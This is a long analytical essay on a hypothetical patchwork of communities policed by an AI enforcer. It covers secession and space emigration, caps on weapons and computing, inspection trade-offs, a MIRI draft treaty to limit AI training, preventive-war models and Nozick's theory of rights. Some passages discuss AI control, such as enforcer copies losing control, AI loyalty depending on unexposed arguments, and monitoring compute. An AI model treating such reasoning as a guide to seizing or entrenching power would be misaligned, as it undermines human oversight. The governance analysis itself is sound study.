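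An AI enforcer might not need to build a reputation. Walter's theory assumes that challengers don't know how determined the government is, so they learn from watching it fight. If communities could inspect the enforcer's goals and see that it would always resist secession, or would always allow it on certain terms, punishing one would teach the others nothing about its resolve. But a breakaway community that became rich and safe would still give others a reason to leave.

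### Leaving the planet

People who emigrated into space would be both leaving and seceding. They would take no one's land and force no neighbours to join them, so two of the main objections to secession on Earth would not apply. They might still pose a greater threat to the enforcer than a breakaway town it could surround. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution may need to prevent unauthorised space travel as well as control dangerous weapons, because people beyond its reach could build their own civilisation until it became a threat. If emigrants started with a millionth of the enforcer's resources and doubled them every year, while the enforcer took ten years to double its own, they would catch up in about 22 years. Growing that fast would take a great deal of energy and raw material, but both are plentiful in space.

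*AGI and Lock-in* makes an exception for an institution that has already sent out its own settlers and controls all the resources within reach. Unauthorised emigrants would probably pose no danger then, because they would have nowhere to grow. An enforcer could therefore let people travel freely if it first took control of everywhere they might go. That would add a very large power to its short list, and any community that wanted to expand beyond Earth would need its permission.

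If the enforcer hadn't done this, it would have to stop a ship early. A pursuer travelling at 11% of the speed of light would need ten years to catch a ship that left a year before it at 10%.

Distance also delays the enforcer's orders. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an enforcer on Earth could police a lunar town almost as easily as one on Earth. A signal to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, long enough for machines to win or lose a battle before an order arrives. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away. If a settlement there rebelled, Earth would learn of it 4.2 years later, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to get there. A settlement that doubled its resources every five years would be about 600 times as strong by the time the fleet arrived. For a settlement a hundred light-years away, the response would take 1,100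 years.

An enforcer could not govern distant settlements from Earth, so it would have to send a copy of itself with each expedition. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this could work even across galaxies too far apart to communicate. If every expedition started with the same stable goals, each could keep them, and rules fixed in advance could settle any differences if two expeditions met again. But copies that agree can't necessarily help each other. Each copy would need a big enough lead over the communities in its star system to survive without reinforcements, and every copy would have to succeed. If each of a thousand copies had an independent 1% chance of losing control within a thousand years, at least one system would almost certainly break away in that time.

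How much a secession would matter depends on whether a settled star system is easy to defend, which is still in dispute. Defenders may well have the advantage that MacAskill expects, since they would have a star's energy and their own factories, while invaders would have only what they had brought. In that case the enforcer could not retake a breakaway system, but the system could not easily conquer its neighbours either. *AGI and Lock-in* leaves the question open in its discussion of alien civilisations, saying that each could keep what it held if nobody could threaten occupied territory, but that the outcome would be hard to predict if invasion or destruction were feasible.

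Destruction may be much easier than invasion. Invaders have to slow down when they arrive, but missiles do not. A one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3,300 one-megaton bombs. If defenders could repel an occupying force but not stop such missiles, the enforcer would be unable to disarm a breakaway system that could still devastate its neighbours.

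## What would the enforcer have to cap, and how would it check?

An enforcer that waited for a revolt or a secession might no longer be able to win, so it would have to limit beforehand what communities could build. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution would need to control military capabilities, movement beyond its reach, and possibly the spread of some ideas.

The cap on military capabilities would have to cover defences, since the enforcer must be able to disarm a community. Escape mostly means unauthorised space travel. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to keep people from getting weapons that could destroy it, so a civilisation that wasn't a patchwork would need some of these controls too.

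Ideas are probably less of a threat to the enforcer. Human dictators censor because their soldiers and officials might change sides, but an enforcer served by loyal AI systems could let people hate it. This suits a patchwork, where communities are supposed to disagree about nearly everything.

There are two possible exceptions. First, the AI systems might stay loyal only if they were never exposed to certain arguments, in which case the enforcer would have to stop people from inventing or spreading those arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* calls this unlikely. The second exception, better AI, is a more serious worry. An enforcer might run on AI that has more stable goals but is less capable than it could be, and a community with more capable AI could then threaten it.

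That threat, like the difficulty of supervising a more capable AI, gives the enforcer a reason to keep its own AI at the frontier or forbid anyone from building a better one. To stay at the frontier, it would have to keep replacing its AI, and each replacement might have slightly different goals. Forbidding better AI would require policing research in every community, including research meant only to cure a disease.

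### Four kinds of cap

Limits on weapons are the most familiar kind of cap. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers and made them scrap dozens of ships. Such a cap puts little burden on civilians if the weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian goods. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft were much harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft.

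The great powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning civilian machines too. Coe and Vaynman mention a ban on all mechanised vehicles, which spies might have been able to check, but it would have left everyone without lorries. The problem is widespread, since Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. Weapons caps also become obsolete when someone invents a different weapon. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank a British battleship and a battlecruiser off Malaya in about two hours.

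A cap on computing power works at an earlier stage, by keeping a community from developing AI that could command an army or design new weapons of any kind. It is also fairly easy to check at present, because advanced AI chips are expensive and only a few companies can make them. But a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same chips, so the cap also holds back drug discovery and anything else that needs a large AI model. Better algorithms and more efficient chips also gradually make the cap ineffective. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a computing threshold to select AI models for further scrutiny, because computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous an AI is.

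The enforcer could cap AI capability directly. A community could then run an enormous computer to forecast the weather, as long as its AI couldn't design a plague. But AI trained for medicine can have dangerous abilities too, so even this cap would stop some medical research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says it would be preferable to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. The enforcer could test a system only after the community already had it, and a system that passed might become more capable later if users found better ways of prompting it.

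A cap on each community's share of total power would restrain a community that outgrew all the others without building weapons. It would also punish success, since a community that reached the limit would have to stop growing, split up or give something away. A community could even breach the cap without growing. If ten equally powerful communities were each limited to 12% of their combined power and an earthquake ruined two of them, the other eight would each hold 12.5%. The cap would not prevent coalitions either, because communities that each stayed within it could still combine.

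Progress would change what the enforcer had to count, even though the percentage could stay the same. An inspector who added up factories, soldiers and computers could miss a community whose power came from one unusual discovery.

### Why a fixed cap has to tighten

A cap on computing power can loosen quickly as algorithms improve. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and forbid unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If this continued, an enforcer that wanted to hold AI at the same level would have to tighten both limits as follows.

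| Years of progress | Limit on training, in operations | Limit on unmonitored clusters, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.02 |

An H100 has three to ten times the computing power of most home computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. After four years the limit would therefore be roughly the power of one home computer, and the enforcer would have to start inspecting computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think doing so would be wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, nearly two years' progress at the average rate.

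Leaving the cap unchanged would only slow AI progress. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that this is true even of a limit below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would still improve AI.

The cap has to tighten like this if the enforcer is guarding against something that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as AI that can design a plague. The cap may not have to tighten if the enforcer only wants to preserve its lead. Suppose the enforcer has a thousand times as much computing power as any community. If everyone's algorithms improve at the same rate, it can let the communities' hardware grow as fast as its own and keep its thousandfold advantage. But if one community's algorithms became three times as efficient every year while the enforcer's stood still, the community would catch up in a little over six years. An enforcer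 at the frontier of AI could therefore set looser caps than one that had stopped improving, at least against threats that depend on relative strength.

### How inspection can help an attacker

A cap is only useful if the enforcer can tell whether communities are obeying it. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit arms, when an agreement could save them all money. If others fear that a state is cheating, it could prove otherwise by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help an attacker, such as where the state's defences are weak.

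In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm secretly and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Inspections have to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. Suppose a community would gain 60 by secretly breaking a cap and lose 40 if caught. Inspectors would then have to catch at least 60% of violations to make cheating unprofitable. If catching more than 50% would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If the community would gain only 20 by cheating, catching a third of violations is enough, and the two sides can reach an agreement.

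Strict caps can be harder to check than generous ones. In Coe and Vaynman's example, limiting a country that is good at nuclear technology to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than banning them, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody is supposed to have any. An enforcer with a big enough lead could therefore allow communities some weapons and inspect them less closely.

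In their most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes was also in charge of Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were big enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either could have helped the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

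Coe and Vaynman reject the view that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, relying on a study by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and plenty against it. They also say that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspections if those hadn't endangered the regime. That is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

Weak states have another reason to keep inspectors out. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

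The trade-off would take a different form in a patchwork. An enforcer with a decisive advantage can already defeat any single community, so it would gain less from knowing where its weapons are. A community would worry more about its neighbours, who might get the inspectors' findings through bribery or hacking and use them if the enforcer collapsed. A community that kept secret weapons as insurance against the enforcer would lose that insurance as soon as an inspector found them.

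### Would an AI inspector help?

American and Soviet negotiators found a partial solution in the 1980s, while working on a treaty to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The two sides eventually agreed to more limited inspections. At one missile plant, the Americans used a sensor that detected whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

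An AI that could search a community's secrets for plots could check its caps in the same way, report only whether the community had broken one, and then erase its own memory. Coe and Vaynman accept that in principle a third party that revealed only whether each side was complying would avoid the trade-off. In practice, both sides would have to trust it. One side might suspect it of hiding violations, and the other might suspect that its enemies had infiltrated the third party, as the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

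A community would want proof that an inspector built by the enforcer had no hidden way of sending secrets out, and the enforcer would want proof that one built by the community had no blind spots. Both would have to verify what an AI would do, the same difficulty rebels would face in trying to merge their AIs. A simple device like the missile sensor is much easier to trust, but it can be used to answer only a narrow question.

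Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot about a community's weapons. If the enforcer could choose a new limit for each question, ten truthful answers would reveal the exact size of any stockpile of up to 1,023 missiles. A community would therefore want to fix the questions in advance, but an enforcer that kept lowering its caps would have to keep asking new ones. If the cap were very low, neighbours who learned that a community was obeying it would also learn that the community was nearly defenceless.

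A report of a violation raises the opposite problem, because it may reveal too little. Other communities would be reluctant to support a punishment based on a report from a machine that had erased the evidence. If the inspector visited a thousand communities every month and made a false accusation in one of every 10,000 visits, it would wrongly accuse about one community a year. An accused community would need a way to contest the charge, so the inspector would have to keep the relevant evidence and show it to a court. That would still expose much less than an ordinary inspection, since the great majority of communities would never be accused.

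An AI inspector would therefore ease the trade-off mostly at places the enforcer already knew about. It could report only on what it had seen, so the enforcer would still need satellites, informants or searches to find an undeclared laboratory.

### A draft treaty to limit AI

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement shows how many rules a cap on computing power might need. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement, and a technical body would monitor chips and research. The draft would not create a central AI or a world army.

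Under the draft, anyone could train an AI with up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the training on site, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. Anything larger would be banned, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Existing models could have no more than 10²³ operations of further training. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

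Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. It could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. In addition to intelligence work, they would use sales records and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum.

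In the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the work to check that the operators had described it honestly. If the inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch them off. A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site elsewhere, and if the council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. To protect secrets, the host could help choose the team, the inspectors would pass on only what was relevant, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Communities in a patchwork would presumably have no such veto.

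The draft assumes its caps will have to change. The head of the technical body could tighten them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI training and better AI chips, to slow the progress that makes tighter caps necessary. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited parts of this research. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers.

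An enforcer that relied on a computing cap might therefore have to control ideas after all, though they would be technical rather than religious or political. Most communities might never notice this control, but one founded by computer scientists would notice immediately.

Under the draft, penalties would begin with extra monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions. If these failed, or if there was no time to try them, members could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Members would have to stop once the threat was over, and they could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing a government. A country could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack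 its facilities if it later tried to build superintelligence. A patchwork that copied this rule would let communities secede but keep them under the cap.

### What the draft would cost

Scher and colleagues say their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, ending the American lead in AI and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. They admit that governments could abuse the powers to monitor computers and researchers, though they think a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in tyranny. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that it is necessary here.

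Some critics think the research ban would partly defeat its own purpose, because safety researchers learn a lot from working with more capable systems. Another objection is that the 16-chip limit is far too strict. By one calculation, 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, and those runs had not caused a catastrophe. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends conservative limits on the grounds that nobody knows how much computing it takes to reach dangerous capabilities. Better algorithms would also shorten the 2,000 years. If they improved threefold each year, then after six years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable AI in under three years.

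The burden of the caps also depends on how long they last. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its goal would be met and its limits could end. Finke recommends a fixed period for an AI agreement, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. Companies with money at stake would then try to meet those conditions on paper, whether or not AI had become safe. A patchwork's enforcer would face the same pressure from any community that wanted a bigger computer. But its caps would have to stay for as long as the patchwork exists, because the enforcer needs the lead they preserve.

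A patchwork's caps would also be harder to enforce than the draft's. Scher and colleagues explain that checking whether someone is training a new AI is much easier than checking what an existing one is used for. They could mostly avoid the harder task because the AI systems of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to do much dangerous research. This is less clearly true of today's systems, and it would be false of the systems in a patchwork whose communities already had advanced AI in their hospitals, schools and workshops. The enforcer would learn very little about what those systems were working on by counting chips. It would have to monitor their work, which might include a patient's medical history or a family's private conversations.

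## May the enforcer act against a community that has attacked no one?

If a cap fails, the enforcer may have to choose between using force against a peaceful community and letting it grow too strong to police. The enforcer may then have a reason to fight even when neither side wants a war.

### Why a declining enforcer may fight now

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that leaves both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a declining state may fight while it still has the advantage. An expansionist community that makes peace only while it is weak cannot credibly make that promise either.

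A declining state can have a motive for war even if it expects no attack, because, as Fearon puts it, the state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. In 1914 Austrian and German leaders thought that a more powerful Russia would push harder in the Balkans, which could break up Austria-Hungary even if Russia never invaded. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Similarly, a community too strong to police could turn inspectors away and bully a weaker neighbour without ever attacking the enforcer, and the enforcer would have to accept it.

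Fearon compares states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other without a sheriff. In a patchwork, the enforcer acts as sheriff between communities, but no one plays that role between the enforcer and a community that is growing more powerful.

In Fearon's model, the rising state has a chance p₁ of winning a war now and a higher chance p₂ from the next period on. The declining state would pay a one-off cost c for a war, and it values next period's benefits at a fraction δ of this period's. It attacks if

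δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

If the declining state is very patient, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side almost vanishes, because a one-off cost hardly matters beside an endless stream of benefits. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that war permanently destroys a share d of everything at stake. When both sides are patient, they are then sure to fight if the chance of winning shifts by Δ in one period and

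Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting, and the right side is what the war would destroy. If war destroys 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make war better than waiting for the declining state.

Suppose a community has a 5% chance of beating the enforcer and will grow until its chance is 45%. If the enforcer fights now, it can expect to keep 95% of the 80% that survives a war, or 76% of everything at stake. If it waits, the community can at most let it have everything until the growth ends. After that, the community will insist on the 36% it could expect from a war, leaving the enforcer 64%. The table gives the enforcer's average share over time, with later years weighted less.

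| Time for the community's chance to rise from 5% to 45% | Enforcer fights now | Enforcer waits and discounts the future by 5% a year | Enforcer waits and discounts the future by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 76% | 66% | 64% |
| Ten years | 76% | 78% | 67% |

The enforcer attacks the fast-growing community in both cases. It leaves the slow-growing one alone if it discounts the future by 5% a year, because ten good years are worth having, but attacks it if it gives the future more weight. Growth of four points a year is far below Powell's threshold, but the threshold only identifies shifts that make war certain, and small shifts add up. An enforcer meant to last for thousands of years would presumably be very patient, so slow growth might not protect a community from it.

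A less destructive war is also more tempting. If war would destroy half of everything at stake, no shift in power would be large enough to meet Powell's condition, but if the enforcer could disarm a community and destroy only 1%, a shift of just over one percentage point would be enough. Schub's *Unfair Fights* reaches the related conclusion that, between states, a larger initial gap in power reduces the shift needed to cause a preventive war, and reports empirical support for it. The huge lead that protects an enforcer from revolt could therefore make it quicker to attack.

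A side that waits can also lose power suddenly if striking first gives a big advantage. If fighting would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, even a patient enforcer and community could not keep the peace if striking first rather than second raised a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself. The European powers that hurried to mobilise in 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

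### Could the two sides make a deal?

Powell argues that the real obstacle to settling a contest for supremacy peacefully is that the loser would have to accept the result while it still had an army. Even if supremacy can't be shared, because a patchwork has either one enforcer or none, the two sides could draw lots for it. If a community had a 30% chance of winning a war, a lottery could give it the same chance without the damage.

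A rising community could instead give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that states which gained territory in classical European politics were expected to let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. A community could hand over half of its new machines, but the enforcer could then more easily demand the other half. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the Soviet Union invaded.

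Small concessions are safer than big ones. In a model Powell takes from Fearon's later work, two states can trade territory bit by bit without fighting as long as each piece changes the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining can break down over a piece that changes the balance all at once, such as a mountain pass. Giving up a community's only chip factory might have the same effect.

A community's rulers may not want a deal even if it suits the community. Powell shows that a ruling faction can prefer war to a settlement if winning would improve its chance of staying in power, even though the war leaves the country with less to share.

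The enforcer could also solve the problem by committing itself in advance. Fearon points out that a declining state would not need to attack early if it could bind itself to fight later instead of giving in to larger demands. Human leaders would find this hard to promise, but someone might build an AI that would do it. The communities would then live under a machine that would fight a ruinous war rather than make a concession, and they would all suffer if a rising community mistook this commitment for a bluff and tested it.

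### What uncertainty changes

The analysis so far assumes the enforcer knows how strong the community will become. Suppose instead that it only suspects the community's chance will jump from 5% to 45%, and otherwise expects no change. A patient enforcer that waits keeps 64% if the jump happens and 96% if it doesn't, compared with 76% from an immediate war. It should attack only if it thinks the jump is more than 62.5% likely. If inspectors could find out in advance whether the jump was coming, the enforcer would do better still by waiting for their report.

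But, as with arms inspections, the community may be unable to reveal the truth safely. Before their 1904 war, Russia greatly underestimated Japan, and Japan might have avoided the war by correcting the mistake. Fearon explains that Russia would not have believed a mere announcement, and that revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

Better information does not always make peace more likely, either. Powell discusses Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much would satisfy him. As it learned more, it concluded that nothing it was willing to give would be enough. An enforcer could likewise decide to attack because of an inspector's report.

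Advanced AI might create both problems at once, because it could shift power very greatly and outsiders could not tell when the shift would come. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

### A small restriction instead of a war

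The enforcer may be able to slow a community down instead of attacking it. Suppose the enforcer loses 2% of everything at stake by limiting the community's computing power, and the limit holds the community's eventual chance of winning to 25%. A patient enforcer then keeps 78%, slightly more than the 76% it could expect from a war. The community gets 20% instead of the 4% expected if the enforcer attacked at once, so it too should prefer the limit.

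Political scientists call low-level operations of this kind hassling when states use them against each other. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, presents it as a way to prevent a preventive war, though many people have seen it as destabilising. *Hassling as Money Burning* gives another reason it might keep the peace. If low-level conflict would continue even after a major war, victory is worth less, and a declining state has less reason to start the war.

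Restrictions can also help when the enforcer doesn't know what a community wants. Yoder argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that limited containment can make a rising state's signals about its intentions more informative. A hostile community has less to gain by posing as friendly if the limits will apply to it anyway.

However, better tools for hassling can backfire. In Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* (2020), the rising state does not know how good its rival is at hassling, so it can't tell how fast it can grow without provoking a response. An enforcer could reduce this danger by publishing its limits and how it would respond to a breach. It would then have to avoid lowering the limits whenever a community came close to them.

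### Nozick's dominant protective association

A strategic reason to attack does not give the enforcer a right to attack. Nozick discusses the question of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, long before he introduces his framework of communities. He asks what a protective association that dominates an area with no government may do about "independents", the people who have not joined it and who punish wrongs themselves.

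Nozick argues that a dominant protective association may stop independents from using unreliable or unfair methods to punish its clients. In his view everyone has the right to resist such methods, but only the association is strong enough to enforce its own judgement of which methods are unfair. It therefore has a monopoly in practice without claiming any special right to one.

The association owes the independents compensation, because their unreliable ways of enforcing justice might never have harmed an innocent person. Nozick's principle of compensation says that people who forbid a merely risky activity for their own safety must make up for the disadvantages they impose. If they forbid an epileptic to drive, for example, they should cover the extra cost of taking taxis instead of running a car. They need not pay a man to stop playing Russian roulette on them, since that is not a normal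 part of anyone's life. The cheapest way to compensate the independents is usually to protect them against the association's clients, at a reduced price if they can't afford the full one.

Nozick holds that people must be compensated if a ban on risky activity puts them at a disadvantage. This principle fits a ban on private war between communities quite well. A community that may no longer raid its neighbour to punish a theft gets the enforcer's protection instead. But if it had armed itself against the enforcer, more of the enforcer's protection would not replace what it had lost. A community founded to do AI research might get nothing for accepting a cap on that research, because Nozick thinks that a manufacturer who loses his most profitable process is not at a disadvantage in the relevant sense if he has other profitable ones.

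### Preemptive attack

Nozick then asks whether the dominant association may forbid others to gain more than a certain amount of power, in case they all unite against it. A patchwork raises almost exactly the same question. He sees why the association would want to do this. In a game he constructs, two rational people without moral scruples would each join an association and try to stop the other from joining one. But he answers no, and supports this by comparing the association to a country at risk of war.

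Under the usual doctrine, a country may strike first if its enemy is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack when it is ready, but not merely because a neighbour is getting stronger and might attack one day. Nozick argues that the difference depends on whether the harm requires a further choice, not on how probable it is. If one country were spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of war on another, the other could act in self-defence, because the wheel could do its damage without any further choice. It could not attack a country that was only arming, even if the chance of an eventual war was the same, because weapons lead to war only if someone later chooses war.

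Nozick tentatively proposes that nobody may forbid an act that is "harmless without a further major decision to commit wrong", unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong. Under this principle, the enforcer may not disarm a community just because it might later choose to attack, or because it might join others, which would take further decisions by several communities. Fear of a coalition is a common motive for preventive war. Levy notes in *Preventive War* that German generals in 1914 expected to remain able to beat Russia alone for years, but feared that by 1917 they would not be able to beat Russia and France together.

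Fearon's declining state attacks because of choices its rival has not yet made, which Nozick forbids. Nozick recognises that people who hold back may be less able to resist when the wrong is committed. He replies only that it is "not absurd" to require this of them, and he offers no theory to support the principle. This is a weak defence of a rule that could make the enforcer lose its lead and everyone else lose their protection.

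Nozick's principle would let the enforcer stop an imperialist community that had announced its plans, although imperialists would then learn to hide them. The enforcer could also forbid an experiment that might release a plague by accident, because the experiment could do harm without anyone making a further decision. An AI project whose makers might lose control of it is similar. The principle therefore supports caps meant to prevent accidents much better than caps on armies.

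### Preventive restraint

Nozick applies the same test to preventive restraint, which means restricting people to reduce the risk that they will violate others' rights. Examples include curfews, gun control and locking up people who have committed no crime but seem likely to. He thinks such restraint might be legitimate for people who are merely "mechanisms now set into operation", with no real ability to decide against doing wrong. Few human beings fit that description. A community that had irrevocably handed its army to an AI built for conquest might fit it, because the AI could start a war without any further decision by the community.

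Even when restraint is legitimate, the people it makes safer must compensate those they restrain. Nozick imagines a detention centre with resort hotels and recreation, so pleasant that outsiders try to get in. He means it to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not as a proposal.

He also observes that restraining only some of the dangerous people may be enough to bring the total danger below a given level, and that they would then compete on the price of accepting restraint. An enforcer could reduce the total amount of unmonitored computing power this way, by inviting offers from communities and buying from those that asked least. But the most determined communities would hold out longest, and they might be the ones the enforcer was worried about.

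### The anarchist reply

Libertarian anarchists, who think a free market could provide protection without a state, believe Nozick conceded too much. Roy Childs made their basic argument in a 1969 open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended a minimal state. If someone sets up a peaceful rival to the state's police, the state must either shut the rival down and become the aggressor, or let it operate and give up the monopoly that makes it a state. An enforcer would face the same choice with a community that built a defence force and did without the enforcer's services.

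The philosopher Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, sides with the anarchists. He distinguishes sharply between starting an attack and making one more likely. An armed robber who tries to enter a house has started an attack, but known robbers who meet for pizza have not. Warren thinks Nozick blurs this distinction by letting the association forbid methods it knows too little about. He agrees with the economist Murray Rothbard, who warned that once fear of risky activities justifies force, "the sky is the limit". By Nozick's reasoning, an enforcer that could not see inside a community could treat its own ignorance as grounds for action.

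Warren also objects to the compensation, because he doubts that there is any fact about what price would be fair without a voluntary exchange. On Nozick's account, the association would do no wrong even if an independent rejected its offer. Childs had joked that the state was itself the compensation for living under it.

Nozick and these critics largely agree about disarmament, since neither would let the enforcer suppress a peaceful community merely for becoming powerful. They disagree about whether Nozick can allow a few exceptions to people's rights without having to allow many more. A patchwork of self-governing communities gives the critics some support, because an enforcer that may prohibit unreliable methods of justice could easily describe a rival's whole army as one.

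Consent would answer much of Warren's objection. He accepts that a state is legitimate if every adult under it has given informed consent, so founders who knowingly agreed to caps would have little ground for complaint, though their grandchildren might have more. Warren's rule against aggressive actions also has trouble with dangers that involve no aggression. He admits that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, and an enforcer would have particular reason to forbid some experiments.

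### Harms that nobody can compensate

Paying for harm afterwards works only if the victims survive to receive the money. Nozick calls death the hardest case because a payment to the victim's relatives or favourite charity does little for the victim. He suggests it might be better to compensate everyone exposed to the risk. But no community could afford to compensate the whole world for the risk from a weapon that might kill nearly everyone.

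The best reason for letting an enforcer act early is that some technologies could let a few people cause a catastrophe that the threat of punishment would not prevent. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from common materials. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but a few would be enough, and punishment would not deter those who were willing to die. He argues that such a world would need preventive policing that could reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act, and that this might require extremely intrusive surveillance.

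If one in a thousand communities would use such a weapon, there would be ten attempts in a patchwork of 10,000. An enforcer with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt after a community has decided to attack would have only a 35% chance of stopping all ten.

Nozick's principle works best when there is time to intervene between the wrong decision and the harm. The enforcer could watch a community spend months converting car factories to make tanks, but a community that already had a pathogen might need only minutes to release it. Nozick declined to say whether rights may give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", so his theory leaves room for an exception. Warren sets out a less strict version of natural rights with an exception for imminent catastrophe, although he does not fully endorse it. That exception might not cover a laboratory that could make a pathogen next year, even if acting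 next year would be too late.

Bostrom's argument does not justify attacking a community that is merely outgrowing the enforcer. The enforcer could reply that its own defeat would be the catastrophe, because nobody would be left to stop the worst weapons, but that reasoning would justify suppressing any community that grew fast, and Rothbard's warning would have come true. A narrower rule would let the enforcer act early only against capabilities that it could not stop in time once someone decided to use them, and only if a milder restriction would not work. That rule would require the enforcer to let a community without such capabilities grow until the two were equally powerful.

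## Do the caps take away the autonomy the patchwork promises?

Most communities would never see the enforcer use force, but all of them would live under its caps. A community could complain that the caps burden it far more than they burden its neighbours, or that the enforcer's powers will keep growing. It could also object to needing the enforcer's permission, even if the enforcer never refused.

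### Three communities under the same cap

Suppose the enforcer limits every community to the same modest amount of computing power and AI capability. A contemplative order whose members pray, keep bees and copy manuscripts never comes near the limit. A yearly inspection may interrupt their silence, but the cap otherwise has no effect on how they live.

A community of biologists loses much more. Its members came together to find out why living cells age, and that work takes large AI models. They may keep their laws, houses and festivals, but the community loses its purpose. The enforcer could soften the loss by running the models on its own machines and sending back the results. Astronomers already work similarly, using telescopes that none of them owns. The biologists would have no secrets from the enforcer, and it would refuse some of their requests, but they could continue most of their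 research.

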